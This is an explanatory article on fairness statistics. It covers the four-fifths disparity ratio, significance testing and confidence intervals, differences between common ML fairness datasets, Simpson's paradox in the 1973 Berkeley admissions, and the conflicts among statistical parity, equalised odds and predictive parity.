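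According to *Statistical Approaches*, the US Labor Department office that oversaw federal contractors used a two-step test for this problem in 2020. The gap between the two groups' rates first had to be at least twice its standard error. The office then considered how large the gap was, and was "likely" to find discrimination if the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.8 and "very likely" to if it was lower. Because a ratio can be low when few people are affected, the office also looked at the rate difference, and was unlikely to act if it was two percentage points or less. For example, rates of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 0.5, but with 500 people per group the gap would fail the first step. With 18,500 per group it would easily pass, but the office would still be unlikely to act because the difference is only one percentage point.

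In the two-step approach, a significant gap shows that the true ratio is probably not one, but not that it is below 0.8. *Statistical Approaches* notes that without a direct test of the latter, a defendant could still attribute an observed ratio below 0.8 to chance. The simplest test is to check whether the whole confidence interval for the ratio lies below 0.8.

### How often the four-fifths rule raises false alarms

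The four-fifths rule on its own doesn't account for chance. Suppose a procedure gives each of 100 men and 100 women the same probability of selection. The lower selection rate will be less than 80% of the higher one about 10% of the time if that probability is 50%, about 30% of the time if it is 30%, and more than half the time if it is 10%. With 1,000 of each sex and a 10% probability of selection, this happens about 10% of the time.

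The rule also misses real disparities. If the true rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, the true ratio is 0.7, but with 100 applicants of each sex the observed ratio will be 0.8 or higher about one time in five.

Statisticians pointed out both kinds of error in two companion articles in *Management Science* soon after the agencies adopted the rule. Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated how often each error occurs with two and with three groups, over a range of true passing rates. Greenberg concluded that the rule would label a substantial fraction of fair procedures discriminatory and let many discriminatory ones through. The article also calculated, for up to ten groups, how many applicants each group needs so that chance differences can be expected to stay within the four-fifths limit. Boardman (1979), in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths"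 Rule*, gave exact error probabilities for an employer who fills a fixed number of places. According to *Statistical Approaches*, the two reached similar conclusions, and Greenberg found that the rule exceeds the usual 5% rate of false alarms without greatly reducing missed cases.

Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers who select in two stages, such as a test followed by an interview. They generated pools of 200, 400 and 2,000 applicants. Majority and minority applicants had the same average scores, so any violation of the 4/5ths rule was a false alarm. In pools of 200 with 12% minority applicants, where the employer accepted 10% or 30% of applicants based on a predictor, false alarms occurred in 10% to 35% of cases.

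The small number of minority applicants largely explains this. Twelve per cent of 200 is 24 people, and if each has a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 2.4. One success more or fewer changes the minority group's rate by about four percentage points.

Whenever a simulated employer violated the rule, Roth and colleagues also ran a significance test. They used Fisher's test for the smaller pools and, for the largest, a chi-squared test, which is equivalent to the z-test when there are two groups. The added test removed many of the false alarms, and they advised employers and officials to combine the rule with a significance test. Combining them does limit false alarms, because a fair procedure that is flagged only when it fails both checks will be flagged no more often than under the test alone, or about 5% of the time.

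The test also misses more real disparities. Suppose a pool has 176 majority applicants with a true selection rate of 30% and 24 minority applicants with a true rate of 15%. The expected z is only about 1.5, so the test would miss this disparity more often than it would detect it. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether a missed disparity or a false alarm is worse. An official deciding whom to investigate can tolerate more false alarms than a court deciding who has broken the law.

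A second set of simulations used realistic differences between ethnic groups' average scores. Employers who gave a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview violated the rule about 75% of the time. Because the groups' scores differed, these violations were not false alarms in the same sense, but a violation could not show whether the cause was the difference in scores, an unfair process, chance or a mixture.

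### Intervals on real datasets

Machine-learning researchers have often reported the ratio without a confidence interval. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, proposed a formula for this interval and applied it to the Adult census data. The formula uses the delta method, which approximates the error in the ratio from the random errors in the counts.

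The ratio of women's to men's rates of high income is 0.36, with a 95% interval from 0.343 to 0.377. Comparing people not classified as white in the dataset with those who are gives a ratio of 0.60, with an interval from 0.566 to 0.635. With about 48,000 people in the data, chance cannot account for either disparity. The logarithmic formula gives nearly the same limits for sex. Almost 90% of the squared error comes from the women's rate, because relatively few women in the data have high incomes.

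Besse and colleagues also checked their method with a bootstrap. They drew people at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the new sample was as large as the original, then recalculated the ratio. They did this 1,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how much the ratio varies by chance. The bootstrap interval was 0.349 to 0.385, and the formula gave 0.349 to 0.384 in the same check.

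Besse and colleagues found a less clear-cut result for German Credit, a dataset of bank customers. The ratio by customers' origin was 0.77, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. The interval excludes one, so the rates probably differ by origin. They conclude that the data cannot show discrimination, because the ratio is not significantly below 0.8, but the data also cannot show that the bank meets that threshold.

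Results this close to a threshold can also change for reasons unrelated to sampling. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examined whether fairness audit results change when the same trained models run with different numerical precision, which slightly changes how a computer rounds. In one comparison, the test was whether a gap between groups stayed within five percentage points. Of the 17 pass-or-fail results whose confidence interval contained that limit, 6 changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did.

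All these formulas assume that each person's outcome is independent of everyone else's. The Boston calculation breaks that assumption because the department tested the same officers every year, although a z of 7.5 leaves a wide margin. Decisions about people who live near each other often break it too, because neighbours share a labour market and local risks. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated cities with fair decision systems and audited them using a measure that compares similar people from different areas. Audits that made no allowance for legitimate local clustering flagged 15.9% of the fair systems, about three times the intended 5%. Audits using a threshold borrowed from another population flagged up to 21.0%. Setting the threshold separately for each city reduced false alarms to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but also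 reduced the share of unfair systems detected from 27.4% to 22.4%.

### The lowest ratio among many groups

Chance can move a ratio further from one when an analyst compares many groups and reports the most extreme result, such as Fairlearn's ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest. Even if every group has the same probability of selection, luck will tend to make some groups' rates lower than others, so this ratio will fall below one.

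Suppose 5,000 people each have a 50% chance of selection, and an analyst divides them into equal groups.

| Number of groups | People per group | Typical lowest rate | Typical highest rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 49.4% | 50.6% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 500 | 46.6% | 53.4% | 0.87 |
| 20 | 250 | 44.1% | 55.9% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 50 | 32.3% | 67.7% | 0.48 |

With 20 groups, a fair procedure typically fails the four-fifths rule, partly because smaller groups have more variable rates and partly because having more groups makes an extreme result more likely. With 100 groups of 500 people each, the typical ratio would be 0.80, compared with 0.87 for ten groups of that size.

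An ordinary significance test does not solve the problem if the analyst picks the two groups after seeing the results. In the row with 20 groups, a z-test on the lowest and highest rates gives a p-value of about 0.008, although the rates differ only by chance.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six ways of summarising differences among many groups, including the ratio of the highest to the lowest. They divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 equal groups and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. All six summaries exaggerated the true differences. As a result, a model could appear less fair by language than by age merely because the data contain more languages (40) than age bands (15).

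The bootstrap made the problem worse, because resampling adds a second source of chance variation to the one already in the data. In a simulation of 100 groups of 50 people, with real differences between the groups, 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value about 15% of the time. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the chance variation from both sources, which raised the figure to 95%. They offer no equivalent correction for the ratio of extremes.

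The correction changed their conclusion about a model trained on the Adult data. They compared the model's true positive rate, the share of high-income people it correctly identified, across races and age bands. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by both race and age, but the corrected ones included zero. The oldest age band made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

Another approach is to test every group but require stronger evidence for each. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on fair data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, keeps that chance below 5%. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) describes a more refined version by Cherian and Candès, who use the bootstrap to give guarantees that hold for all groups at once.

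Stricter tests make it even harder to detect a disparity in a small group. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the smallest group in which any result could count as evidence of disadvantage. If a model refuses 90% of people overall, the minimum is 35 members, all refused, because a fair model would refuse all 35 only about 2.5% of the time. Analysts sometimes leave such small groups out of an audit to keep the ratio stable, but Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise already marginalised people.

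## Can ratios from different datasets be compared?

Ratios from two datasets are comparable only if the datasets use similar outcome definitions, inclusion criteria and sampling methods. The datasets that fairness researchers use most differ in all three. A single dataset can raise the same problem if it combines groups of applicants who faced different odds, as the 1973 admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, show.

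### Well-known datasets side by side

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 datasets and gives group sizes and outcomes for each. The table uses five of them, and all its rates are base rates. Adult and KDD Census-Income come from US census surveys of the mid-1990s, and German Credit describes 1,000 bank customers from 1973 to 1975. COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and Law School covers students at 163 US law schools in 1991.

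| Dataset | Favourable outcome | Unprivileged group | Privileged group | Ratio | Difference | Adverse ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Census-Income, by sex | Income above $50,000 | 148,109 women, 2.5% | 136,447 men, 10.0% | 0.25 | 7.5 points | 1.08 |
| Adult, by sex | Income above $50,000 | 14,700 women, 11.4% | 30,500 men, 31.3% | 0.36 | 19.9 points | 1.29 |
| COMPAS, by race | No rearrest within two years | 3,175 Black defendants, 47.7% | 2,103 white defendants, 60.9% | 0.78 | 13.2 points | 1.34 |
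| Law School, by race | Passing the bar exam | 3,307 non-white students, 72.3% | 17,491 white students, 92.1% | 0.78 | 19.9 points | 3.5 |
| German Credit, by age | Good credit risk | 190 people aged 25 or under, 57.9% | 810 people over 25, 72.8% | 0.79 | 14.9 points | 1.55 |
| German Credit, by sex | Good credit risk | 310 women, 64.8% | 690 men, 72.3% | 0.90 | 7.5 points | 1.27 |

The ratios and differences come from unrounded rates where the counts allow it. The COMPAS rates are Barach's. The Adult rates are slightly higher than Barach's because Le Quy and colleagues dropped 3,620 of the 48,842 records for having missing values, but the Adult ratio is 0.36 with either set of rates.

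The table is sorted from the lowest ratio to the highest, but the differences are in a quite different order. KDD Census-Income has the lowest ratio, 0.25, but its difference of 7.5 points is the same as for German Credit by sex, which has the ratio closest to 1. Adult and Law School have the same difference as each other, but their ratios are 0.36 and 0.78.

COMPAS, Law School and German Credit by age all have ratios just below the four-fifths line of 0.8, but non-white law students failed the bar exam 3.5 times as often as white students, while Black defendants in COMPAS were rearrested 1.34 times as often as white defendants. By the adverse ratio, Law School has the largest disparity in the table and KDD Census-Income the smallest.

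The odds ratio at least ranks the datasets the same way whichever outcome the analyst counts. It is 0.22 for Law School, 0.23 for KDD Census-Income, 0.28 for Adult, 0.51 for German Credit by age, 0.58 for COMPAS and 0.71 for German Credit by sex. The first three odds ratios are close together, although the disparity ratios for those datasets are far apart.

### Rearrest or no rearrest

In COMPAS, a label of 1 means the defendant was rearrested. An analyst who treats 1 as the good outcome gets a ratio of 1.34 instead of 0.78, and a check that flags only ratios below 0.8 would pass the dataset.

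Le Quy and colleagues' own results show how this coding can mislead. They treat rearrest as the positive class and subtract the protected group's rate of positive predictions from the other group's. They interpret a negative result as discrimination against the non-protected group. Their baseline model's result for COMPAS is −0.34 because it predicted rearrest far more often for Black defendants, but under their interpretation this would mean that the model discriminates against white defendants.

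A published ratio can also be ambiguous if the rates are missing. Besse and colleagues report a ratio of 0.76 for COMPAS, comparing non-Caucasian with Caucasian defendants. That is close to both 0.78, the ratio for avoiding rearrest, and 0.75, the white rearrest rate divided by the Black rearrest rate. Without the two rates, a reader can't tell which outcome the 0.76 refers to.

Other researchers use a different outcome altogether. *Reranking individuals* (2024) gives the COMPAS target as "low risk", with a rate of 52.2% among 5,278 defendants. Among the same number of Black and white defendants in the table, 53.0% avoided rearrest. The two percentages are nearly equal, but a risk category is somebody's judgement about a defendant, and a rearrest is something that happened later. (Even a rearrest is only a proxy for reoffending, since it depends on the police as well as on the defendant.)

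### Who is in the data

Adult and KDD Census-Income use the same $50,000 income threshold, and their data come from the same national survey programme at nearly the same time. Yet about 25% of people in Adult are above the threshold, compared with 6% in KDD Census-Income. Part of the reason may be that the datasets define income slightly differently, but the larger reason is probably that they include different people. Everybody in Adult is at least 17 and works at least one hour a week, whereas KDD Census-Income includes babies and people who did no paid work all year.

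Adding people who cannot get the outcome to both groups lowers both rates. If an analyst doubled each group in Adult by adding children without an income, the rates would fall from 11.4% and 31.3% to 5.7% and 15.6%. The difference would halve but the ratio would still be 0.36, so the ratio is more robust to this kind of change.

The ratio stays the same, however, only if the additions are in proportion. From Adult to KDD Census-Income, the men's rate falls by a factor of about three and the women's by about four and a half. Women are a third of the people in Adult but slightly more than half in KDD Census-Income, as one would expect if Adult's entry conditions exclude more women than men.

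Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues (2022), in *Smallset Timelines*, measured the effect of such conditions in Californian census data from 2015. They kept only people over 16 who had earned more than $100 and usually worked at least one hour a week. In this group, 43.8% of women had incomes above the median of $36,000. Half of the whole group was above the median, so the men's rate must have been about 55%, which gives a women-to-men ratio of roughly 0.79. When they removed the conditions on earnings and work but kept the income line at $36,000, the women's rate fell to 29.4%. The two conditions had excluded 43% of the women and 32% of the men.

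The first version describes inequality among people with jobs, while the second also counts people without jobs, more of whom are women. Neither is wrong, but the ratio of 0.79 from the first and a ratio from the second measure different things.

### Where the line is

Income is a number, so somebody has to turn it into a yes-or-no outcome by choosing a line. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, examined how much Adult's $50,000 line matters. Adult contains only the yes-or-no label, so they first had to recover the incomes:

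1. They traced Adult to a 1994 supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly US household survey, by matching its columns one at a time against the survey's variables.
2. They rebuilt a slightly larger dataset of 49,531 people that includes each person's actual income.
3. They moved the line from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each position they trained a standard model and measured the gap between groups in the model's positive predictions.

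The $50,000 income threshold in Adult was high. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile. It was the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women, so about one in nine women earned more. When Ding and colleagues changed the threshold, the measured gap between groups varied substantially. They concluded that in many cases the $50,000 threshold understates the broader picture.

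That conclusion depends on measuring disparity by a difference, as they did. The cut-off model with two equally wide bell curves, which Scanlan used for test scores, shows what a ratio would do. If the curves describe incomes on a suitable scale, Adult's recorded rates of 31.3% and 11.4% correspond to a distance of 0.72 standard deviations between men and women. Moving the line while keeping that distance gives:

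| Men above the line | Women above the line | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71% | 0.79 | 19 points |
| 50% | 24% | 0.47 | 26 points |
| 31% (Adult's line) | 11% | 0.36 | 20 points |
| 10% | 2% | 0.23 | 8 points |

The disparity looks smaller by the difference and larger by the ratio at Adult's line than at a line drawn at the men's median. These figures are calculated, not measured, but the last row is close to the actual rates in KDD Census-Income, 10.0% of men and 2.5% of women. The lower base rates alone could therefore account for most of the gap between that dataset's ratio of 0.25 and Adult's 0.36.

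The choice of income threshold also affected Ding and colleagues' tests of methods for making models fairer. Equalising the groups' rates reduced the model's accuracy significantly more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. At high thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that the confidence intervals for some measures became too wide for a useful comparison.

The share of people who earn more than a fixed dollar amount can change from year to year. Ding and colleagues released a software package, folktables, that builds new datasets from recent census surveys. Its main income task keeps the $50,000 line so that it can replace Adult. But about 37% of people in the 2018 data are above that line, compared with about 24% in Adult. Even if the distance between two groups had stayed the same, the ratio would be closer to one in the newer dataset.

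The ratio from an exam also depends on the pass mark. The Ricci dataset records the New Haven firefighters' promotion exam that led to the Supreme Court case. Its positive label is "promotion", although the city discarded the results. Le Quy and colleagues found that everybody with a combined score of 70 or more has this label. About 15 of the 50 non-white candidates and 41 of the 68 white candidates reached that score, a ratio of 0.50.

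Narrowing the definition of the outcome has the same effect as raising the threshold. Le Quy and colleagues describe a second COMPAS file that records only rearrests for violent crimes. In that file, based on their figures, about 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested. The ratio for avoiding rearrest rises from 0.78 to 0.90, which would pass the four-fifths rule, while the adverse ratio rises from 1.34 to about 1.8.

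### Sampling by outcome

Dataset builders can also set the base rate directly by choosing how many people with each outcome to include. German Credit contains exactly 700 good and 300 bad credit risks. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping consulted the original German documentation and reported that the sample heavily over-represents bad risks.

If only 5% of the bank's loans actually went bad, each bad risk in the dataset should count for about an eighth as much as a good one. With that correction, 91.8% of the younger customers and 95.6% of the older ones are good risks. The ratio by age rises from 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule, to 0.96, which passes it, and the difference falls from 14.9 percentage points to 3.8.

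The odds ratio is 0.51 before and after the correction, because collecting extra bad risks multiplies both groups' odds by the same number. For datasets sampled by outcome, comparing odds ratios is therefore safer than comparing the ratios or differences of the rates.

Grömping found a second problem, which affects the last row of the first table. The original data combine sex and marital status in one column, and one of its codes covers both single men and women who are not single. The usual split into 310 women and 690 men therefore cannot be right, so the ratio of 0.90 by sex is unreliable. The age column doesn't have this problem.

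The COMPAS dataset contains too many rearrested people. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica, the news organisation that compiled the data, had applied a two-year cut-off to defendants who were not rearrested but mistakenly not to those who were. As a result, the dataset kept over 40% more rearrested people than it should have. Barenstein's correction lowered the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

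If the error affected Black and white defendants equally, correcting it would lower their rearrest rates from 52.3% and 39.1% to about 43% and 31%. Without any change in how defendants were treated, the ratio for avoiding rearrest would rise from 0.78 to 0.82, crossing the four-fifths line, while the adverse ratio would get slightly worse, from 1.34 to 1.40.

### What researchers use now

Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used Adult, and the title of their own paper called for retiring the dataset. But in September 2026 Narla still described COMPAS, Adult and German Credit as the usual choices for testing a method on a single dataset. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses those three and a US survey of medical spending. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) cites a figure that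 90% of fairness papers use no more than three datasets.

Narla used the newer folktables in place of Adult, and took three of the study's eight evaluations from FairGround, a collection that Simson and colleagues published in 2025 to broaden the range of available datasets. Folktables is the better choice for studying how a ratio depends on dataset design, because its users can change the income threshold and the inclusion criteria.

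Datasets with the same name can contain different data, and their ratios can describe different outcomes. The Law School dataset in the first table records whether 20,798 students passed the bar exam. Narla's version of it has 18,692 records. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) also uses a dataset called Law School, but this one contains more than 100,000 applications from 2005 to 2007 and records admission to law school, an earlier stage of a legal career. Nearly nine in ten students in the first dataset passed the exam, partly because law schools had already turned away the applicants they thought would fail.

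### Pooling: the Berkeley admissions

Berkeley's graduate school received applications from 8,442 men and 4,321 women for the autumn of 1973. It admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's, calculated from the exact counts, was 0.78. With nearly 13,000 applicants, chance could not explain the gap. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated it in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, published in *Science* in 1975.

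At Berkeley each department chose its own students, so they looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, only four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected. Six had admitted significantly fewer men. The counts for the six largest departments, which come as an example dataset with the statistics software R, show the same pattern:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Ratio |
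|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | 1.33 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 1.08 |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | 0.92 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | 1.06 |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | 0.86 |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | 1.19 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) | 0.68 |

Every department has a ratio above 0.8, and four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the ratio for all six together is 0.68. The combined ratio is lower because most women applied to departments that rejected most people of either sex. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants, and 51% of the men applied to one of them, compared with 7% of the women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

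### A stratified estimate

An analyst who wants one figure for all six departments, but without the effect of where people applied, can use a stratified estimate. It compares women and men within each department (the stratum) and then combines the results. The usual method is named after Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, who published it in 1959 for studies of disease. In its version for ratios, let w women and m men apply to a department, N in total, and let the department admit a of the women and c of the men. Then:

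Stratified ratio = sum of (a × m / N) ÷ sum of (c × w / N)

For department A, the first term is 89 × 825 / 933 = 78.7 and the second is 512 × 108 / 933 = 59.3. Summing each term over all six departments gives a ratio of 278.7 / 263.4 = 1.06. Within departments, women were slightly more likely than men to be admitted, but chance could easily produce a difference this small. Across the whole graduate school, Bickel and colleagues found a small but statistically significant advantage for women.

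The formula gives most weight to departments where many people of both sexes applied. Other weights are just as defensible and give different results. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, 555 of the 1,835 women would have got in. In fact 557 did, so the ratio is 1.00. If each department had instead admitted men at its rate for women, 1,389 men would have got in, not 1,198, and the ratio is 1.16. The higher figure depends heavily on department A, where only 108 women applied. An adjusted ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states the weights.

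### When stratifying hides a disparity

The stratified ratio leaves out whatever put people into different strata. That is appropriate for judging the decisions of Berkeley's departments, because the applicants chose where to apply, but it would be wrong if the decision-maker had done the sorting. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with the same qualifications apply to a company. Its recruiters send 80 of the men and 20 of the women to a division that hires half of its candidates, and everyone else to a division that hires a tenth. The company hires 42 men and 18 women, a ratio of 0.43. Each division hires men and women at the same rate, so the stratified ratio is 1.00 and doesn't reflect the recruiters' steering.

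Job grades, salary bands and performance ratings often carry the same risk, since the employer assigns them. An analyst who stratifies by one of them assumes the employer assigned it without bias, so it makes sense to calculate the ratio for the assignment first. In the example, the recruiters sent 20% of the women and 80% of the men to the better division, a ratio of 0.25.

Bickel and colleagues argued that upbringing and schooling had steered women applying to Berkeley towards more crowded and less well funded fields, and they did not blame the admissions committees for this. But the number of places in each field is also a decision, and a university that funds few places in the subjects women choose will admit fewer women, even if every department is fair. For a study of access to graduate education, the pooled ratio of 0.78 is the relevant figure.

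Combining strata can also cancel out disparities that run in opposite directions. If one department admits 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and another does the reverse, the stratified ratio is exactly 1, although the departments' own ratios are 0.5 and 2. In the Berkeley figures, the stratified ratio is above 1 only because of department A, and it is 0.98 for the other five departments. Reports need to list each department's ratio next to any combined figure, which means little if the departments' ratios vary widely.

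Very fine strata create a different problem, because a stratum with people of only one sex adds nothing to either sum in the formula and so drops out of the estimate. If an analyst stratifies employees by department, grade, year of hiring and job title, most strata may contain only men or only women. The estimate then uses only the few strata that contain both, which in a heavily segregated company are the least typical.

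## What does the ratio say about a model when the groups differ in the outcome it predicts?

When an outcome is more common in one group than another, an accurate model will predict it more often for that group. A model's disparity ratio therefore depends on the groups' base rates as well as on the model's mistakes. Whether a low ratio counts against the model also depends on why the base rates differ, and people disagree about why they do.

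### From base rates to selection rates

Suppose a company uses a model to choose people for a training course by predicting who would pass. The model's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people who would pass that it selects. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would fail that it selects. If b is a group's base rate, here the share who would pass, then:

Selection rate = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

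A perfect model has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so each group's selection rate equals its base rate. If 20% of unprivileged applicants and 40% of privileged applicants would pass, a perfect model has a disparity ratio of 0.5.

Now suppose a model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups. The company uses it for an ordinary course and for an elite course that very few people would pass. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants from each group.

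| Course and group | Would pass | Selected, would pass | Selected, would fail | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unprivileged | 200 | 160 | 80 | 24% |
| Ordinary, privileged | 400 | 320 | 60 | 38% |
| Elite, unprivileged | 10 | 8 | 99 | 10.7% |
| Elite, privileged | 20 | 16 | 98 | 11.4% |

The ratio of base rates is 0.5 for both courses, and the model makes errors at the same rates in both groups. But its disparity ratio is 0.63 for the ordinary course, which fails the four-fifths rule, and 0.94 for the elite course, which passes.

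Rearranging the formula shows why:

Selection rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × b

Only the last part depends on the group. For the elite course, it adds 0.7 points for unprivileged applicants and 1.4 for privileged ones, on top of the 10 points that both groups get from the FPR. Most of the people selected would fail the course, and these mistakes pull the ratio towards one. If the company cut the model's FPR from 10% to 1% in both groups, the selection rates would be 1.8% and 2.6% and the ratio would be 0.69, so the model would fail a rule that it passed when it was less accurate.

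When both groups have the same error rates, the model's ratio can't be lower than the ratio of base rates. A lower ratio therefore shows that the error rates differ. For example, Barach's model of the Adult census data had a ratio of 0.078, compared with 0.36 in the data, so the model must have had different error rates for women and men.

### When the errors differ

The formula can also help separate the effect of base rates from the effect of errors. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, use an imaginary lender with 100 applicants:

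| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Approved among those who would repay | 28 of 40 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Approved among those who would default | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 36 of 60 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

The ratio of blue to orange approvals is 0.5. If the model had the same error rates for the blue group as for the orange group, it would approve 55% of the blue group and the ratio would rise to 0.92. If the blue group instead had the orange group's base rate but kept its own error rates, the ratio would rise only to 0.56. Most of this disparity therefore comes from the difference in error rates, whereas the disparity in the training-course example comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

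A model can apply the same rule to both groups and still have unequal error rates. Suppose a lender's applicants are either strong, with an 80% chance of repaying, or weak, with a 20% chance, and the lender approves only the strong ones. If 60% of the privileged group and 30% of the unprivileged group are strong, the base rates of repayment are 56% and 38%. The lender approves 86% of privileged applicants who would repay but only 63% of unprivileged ones, because weak applicants make up a larger share of the unprivileged group's repayers. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) cites the result that a single threshold will typically produce different error rates when the groups' risks are distributed differently.

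### Why equal selection and equal errors conflict

A model satisfies equalised odds if it has the same TPR and the same FPR in each group. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's then gives:

Gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

Statistical parity requires the left side to be zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR. A person who would pass the course then has the same chance of selection as one who would fail, so the model's choices are no better than random selection. An informative model therefore can't satisfy both conditions when base rates differ.

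Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive the same result and examine what a model must give up. In their example, a bank chooses which mortgage applications to consider. A third of the experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the young workers. The table lists the rates for experienced workers first, then young workers.

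| Model | TPR | FPR | Selection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 1.00 |
| Equal error rates | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% | 0.78 |
| Equal selection and TPR | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% | 1.00 |
| Equal selection and FPR | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% | 1.00 |

The model with equal error rates is informative, but its ratio is just below the four-fifths line. The other two informative models have a ratio of one, but their error rates differ between the groups. One is much more likely to select a young worker who would not repay than an experienced worker who would not. The other fails to select more than half of the experienced workers who would repay, but only a fifth of the young workers who would.

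Bargh and colleagues use a graph of TPR against FPR to show how the conflict depends on the imbalance in base rates. For a fixed selection rate q, the combinations available to a group with base rate b form a straight line with slope −(1 − b) / b. The slope is −2 for the experienced workers and −9 for the young ones. The two lines cross only where TPR and FPR both equal q, as they do when selection is random. The more the base rates differ, the faster the lines separate as the model becomes more informative.

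The same formula shows how large the difference in errors must be. If both selection rates stay at 30%, both TPRs at 70% and the experienced workers' FPR at 10%, the young workers' FPR depends on how many of them would repay. It must be 13% if 30% would repay, 20% if 20% would, and 26% if 10% would.

These results concern exact parity. The four-fifths rule is looser, and an informative model with equal error rates can pass it, as in the elite course. But in the ordinary course, a model with a TPR of 80% would need an FPR of at least 30% to pass. To meet the rule while keeping the same TPR, the company would have to select three times as many people who would fail.

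An auditor often has only the selection rates. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't directly calculate its TPR or FPR. Bargh and colleagues give this as a reason why statistical parity, which requires no record of true outcomes, is popular. They note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends an equivalent comparison for assessing whether risk profiling discriminates. They advise auditors to look for or estimate differences in base rates before interpreting the result, because groups can have equal selection rates without equal error rates, or the reverse.

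### Equal success among those selected

A lender may care more about whether the people it approves repay at the same rate in each group. This condition, called predictive parity, also conflicts with the other two when base rates differ.

Garg and colleagues show that a model can have both predictive parity and statistical parity only if the ratio of the groups' TPRs is the inverse of the ratio of their base rates. Suppose the training company selects 20% of each group for the ordinary course, and 80% of those selected in each group would pass. The company has then correctly selected 16% of each group. Since 20% of all unprivileged applicants and 40% of all privileged applicants would pass, it has selected 80% of the unprivileged applicants who would pass but only 40% of the privileged ones. If the base rates were 5% and 50%, a model with both kinds of parity could select at most a tenth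 of the privileged applicants who would pass.

They also show that predictive parity and equalised odds are incompatible when base rates differ, unless prediction is perfect. The exception is slightly wider than they state. A model with no false positives, so that everyone it selects succeeds, also satisfies both conditions if it selects the same share of the people who would succeed in each group. When base rates differ, no model that correctly selects at least one person can satisfy all three conditions.

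A model can satisfy predictive parity and still enlarge a disparity. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use a stricter version that also requires equal outcome rates across groups among the people the model rejects. The lender with strong and weak applicants meets this condition, since in both groups 80% of the applicants it approves and 20% of those it rejects would repay. But its approval rates differ by 30 points, while the base rates differ by only 18. They prove that under this condition the gap in selection rates is never smaller than the gap in recorded outcomes, and can be almost 100 points.

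### Real differences or biased records

All these calculations take the recorded outcomes as given. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the quality a decision-maker cares about, such as knowledge of a job, from what the decision-maker can measure, such as years of experience. It describes two assumptions about how these are related. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are essentially accurate, so measured differences between groups are real. Under "we're all equal", the groups have similar abilities, so measured differences come largely from the way people or institutions produced the records. The data alone can't show which assumption is true, because the quality itself can't be observed.

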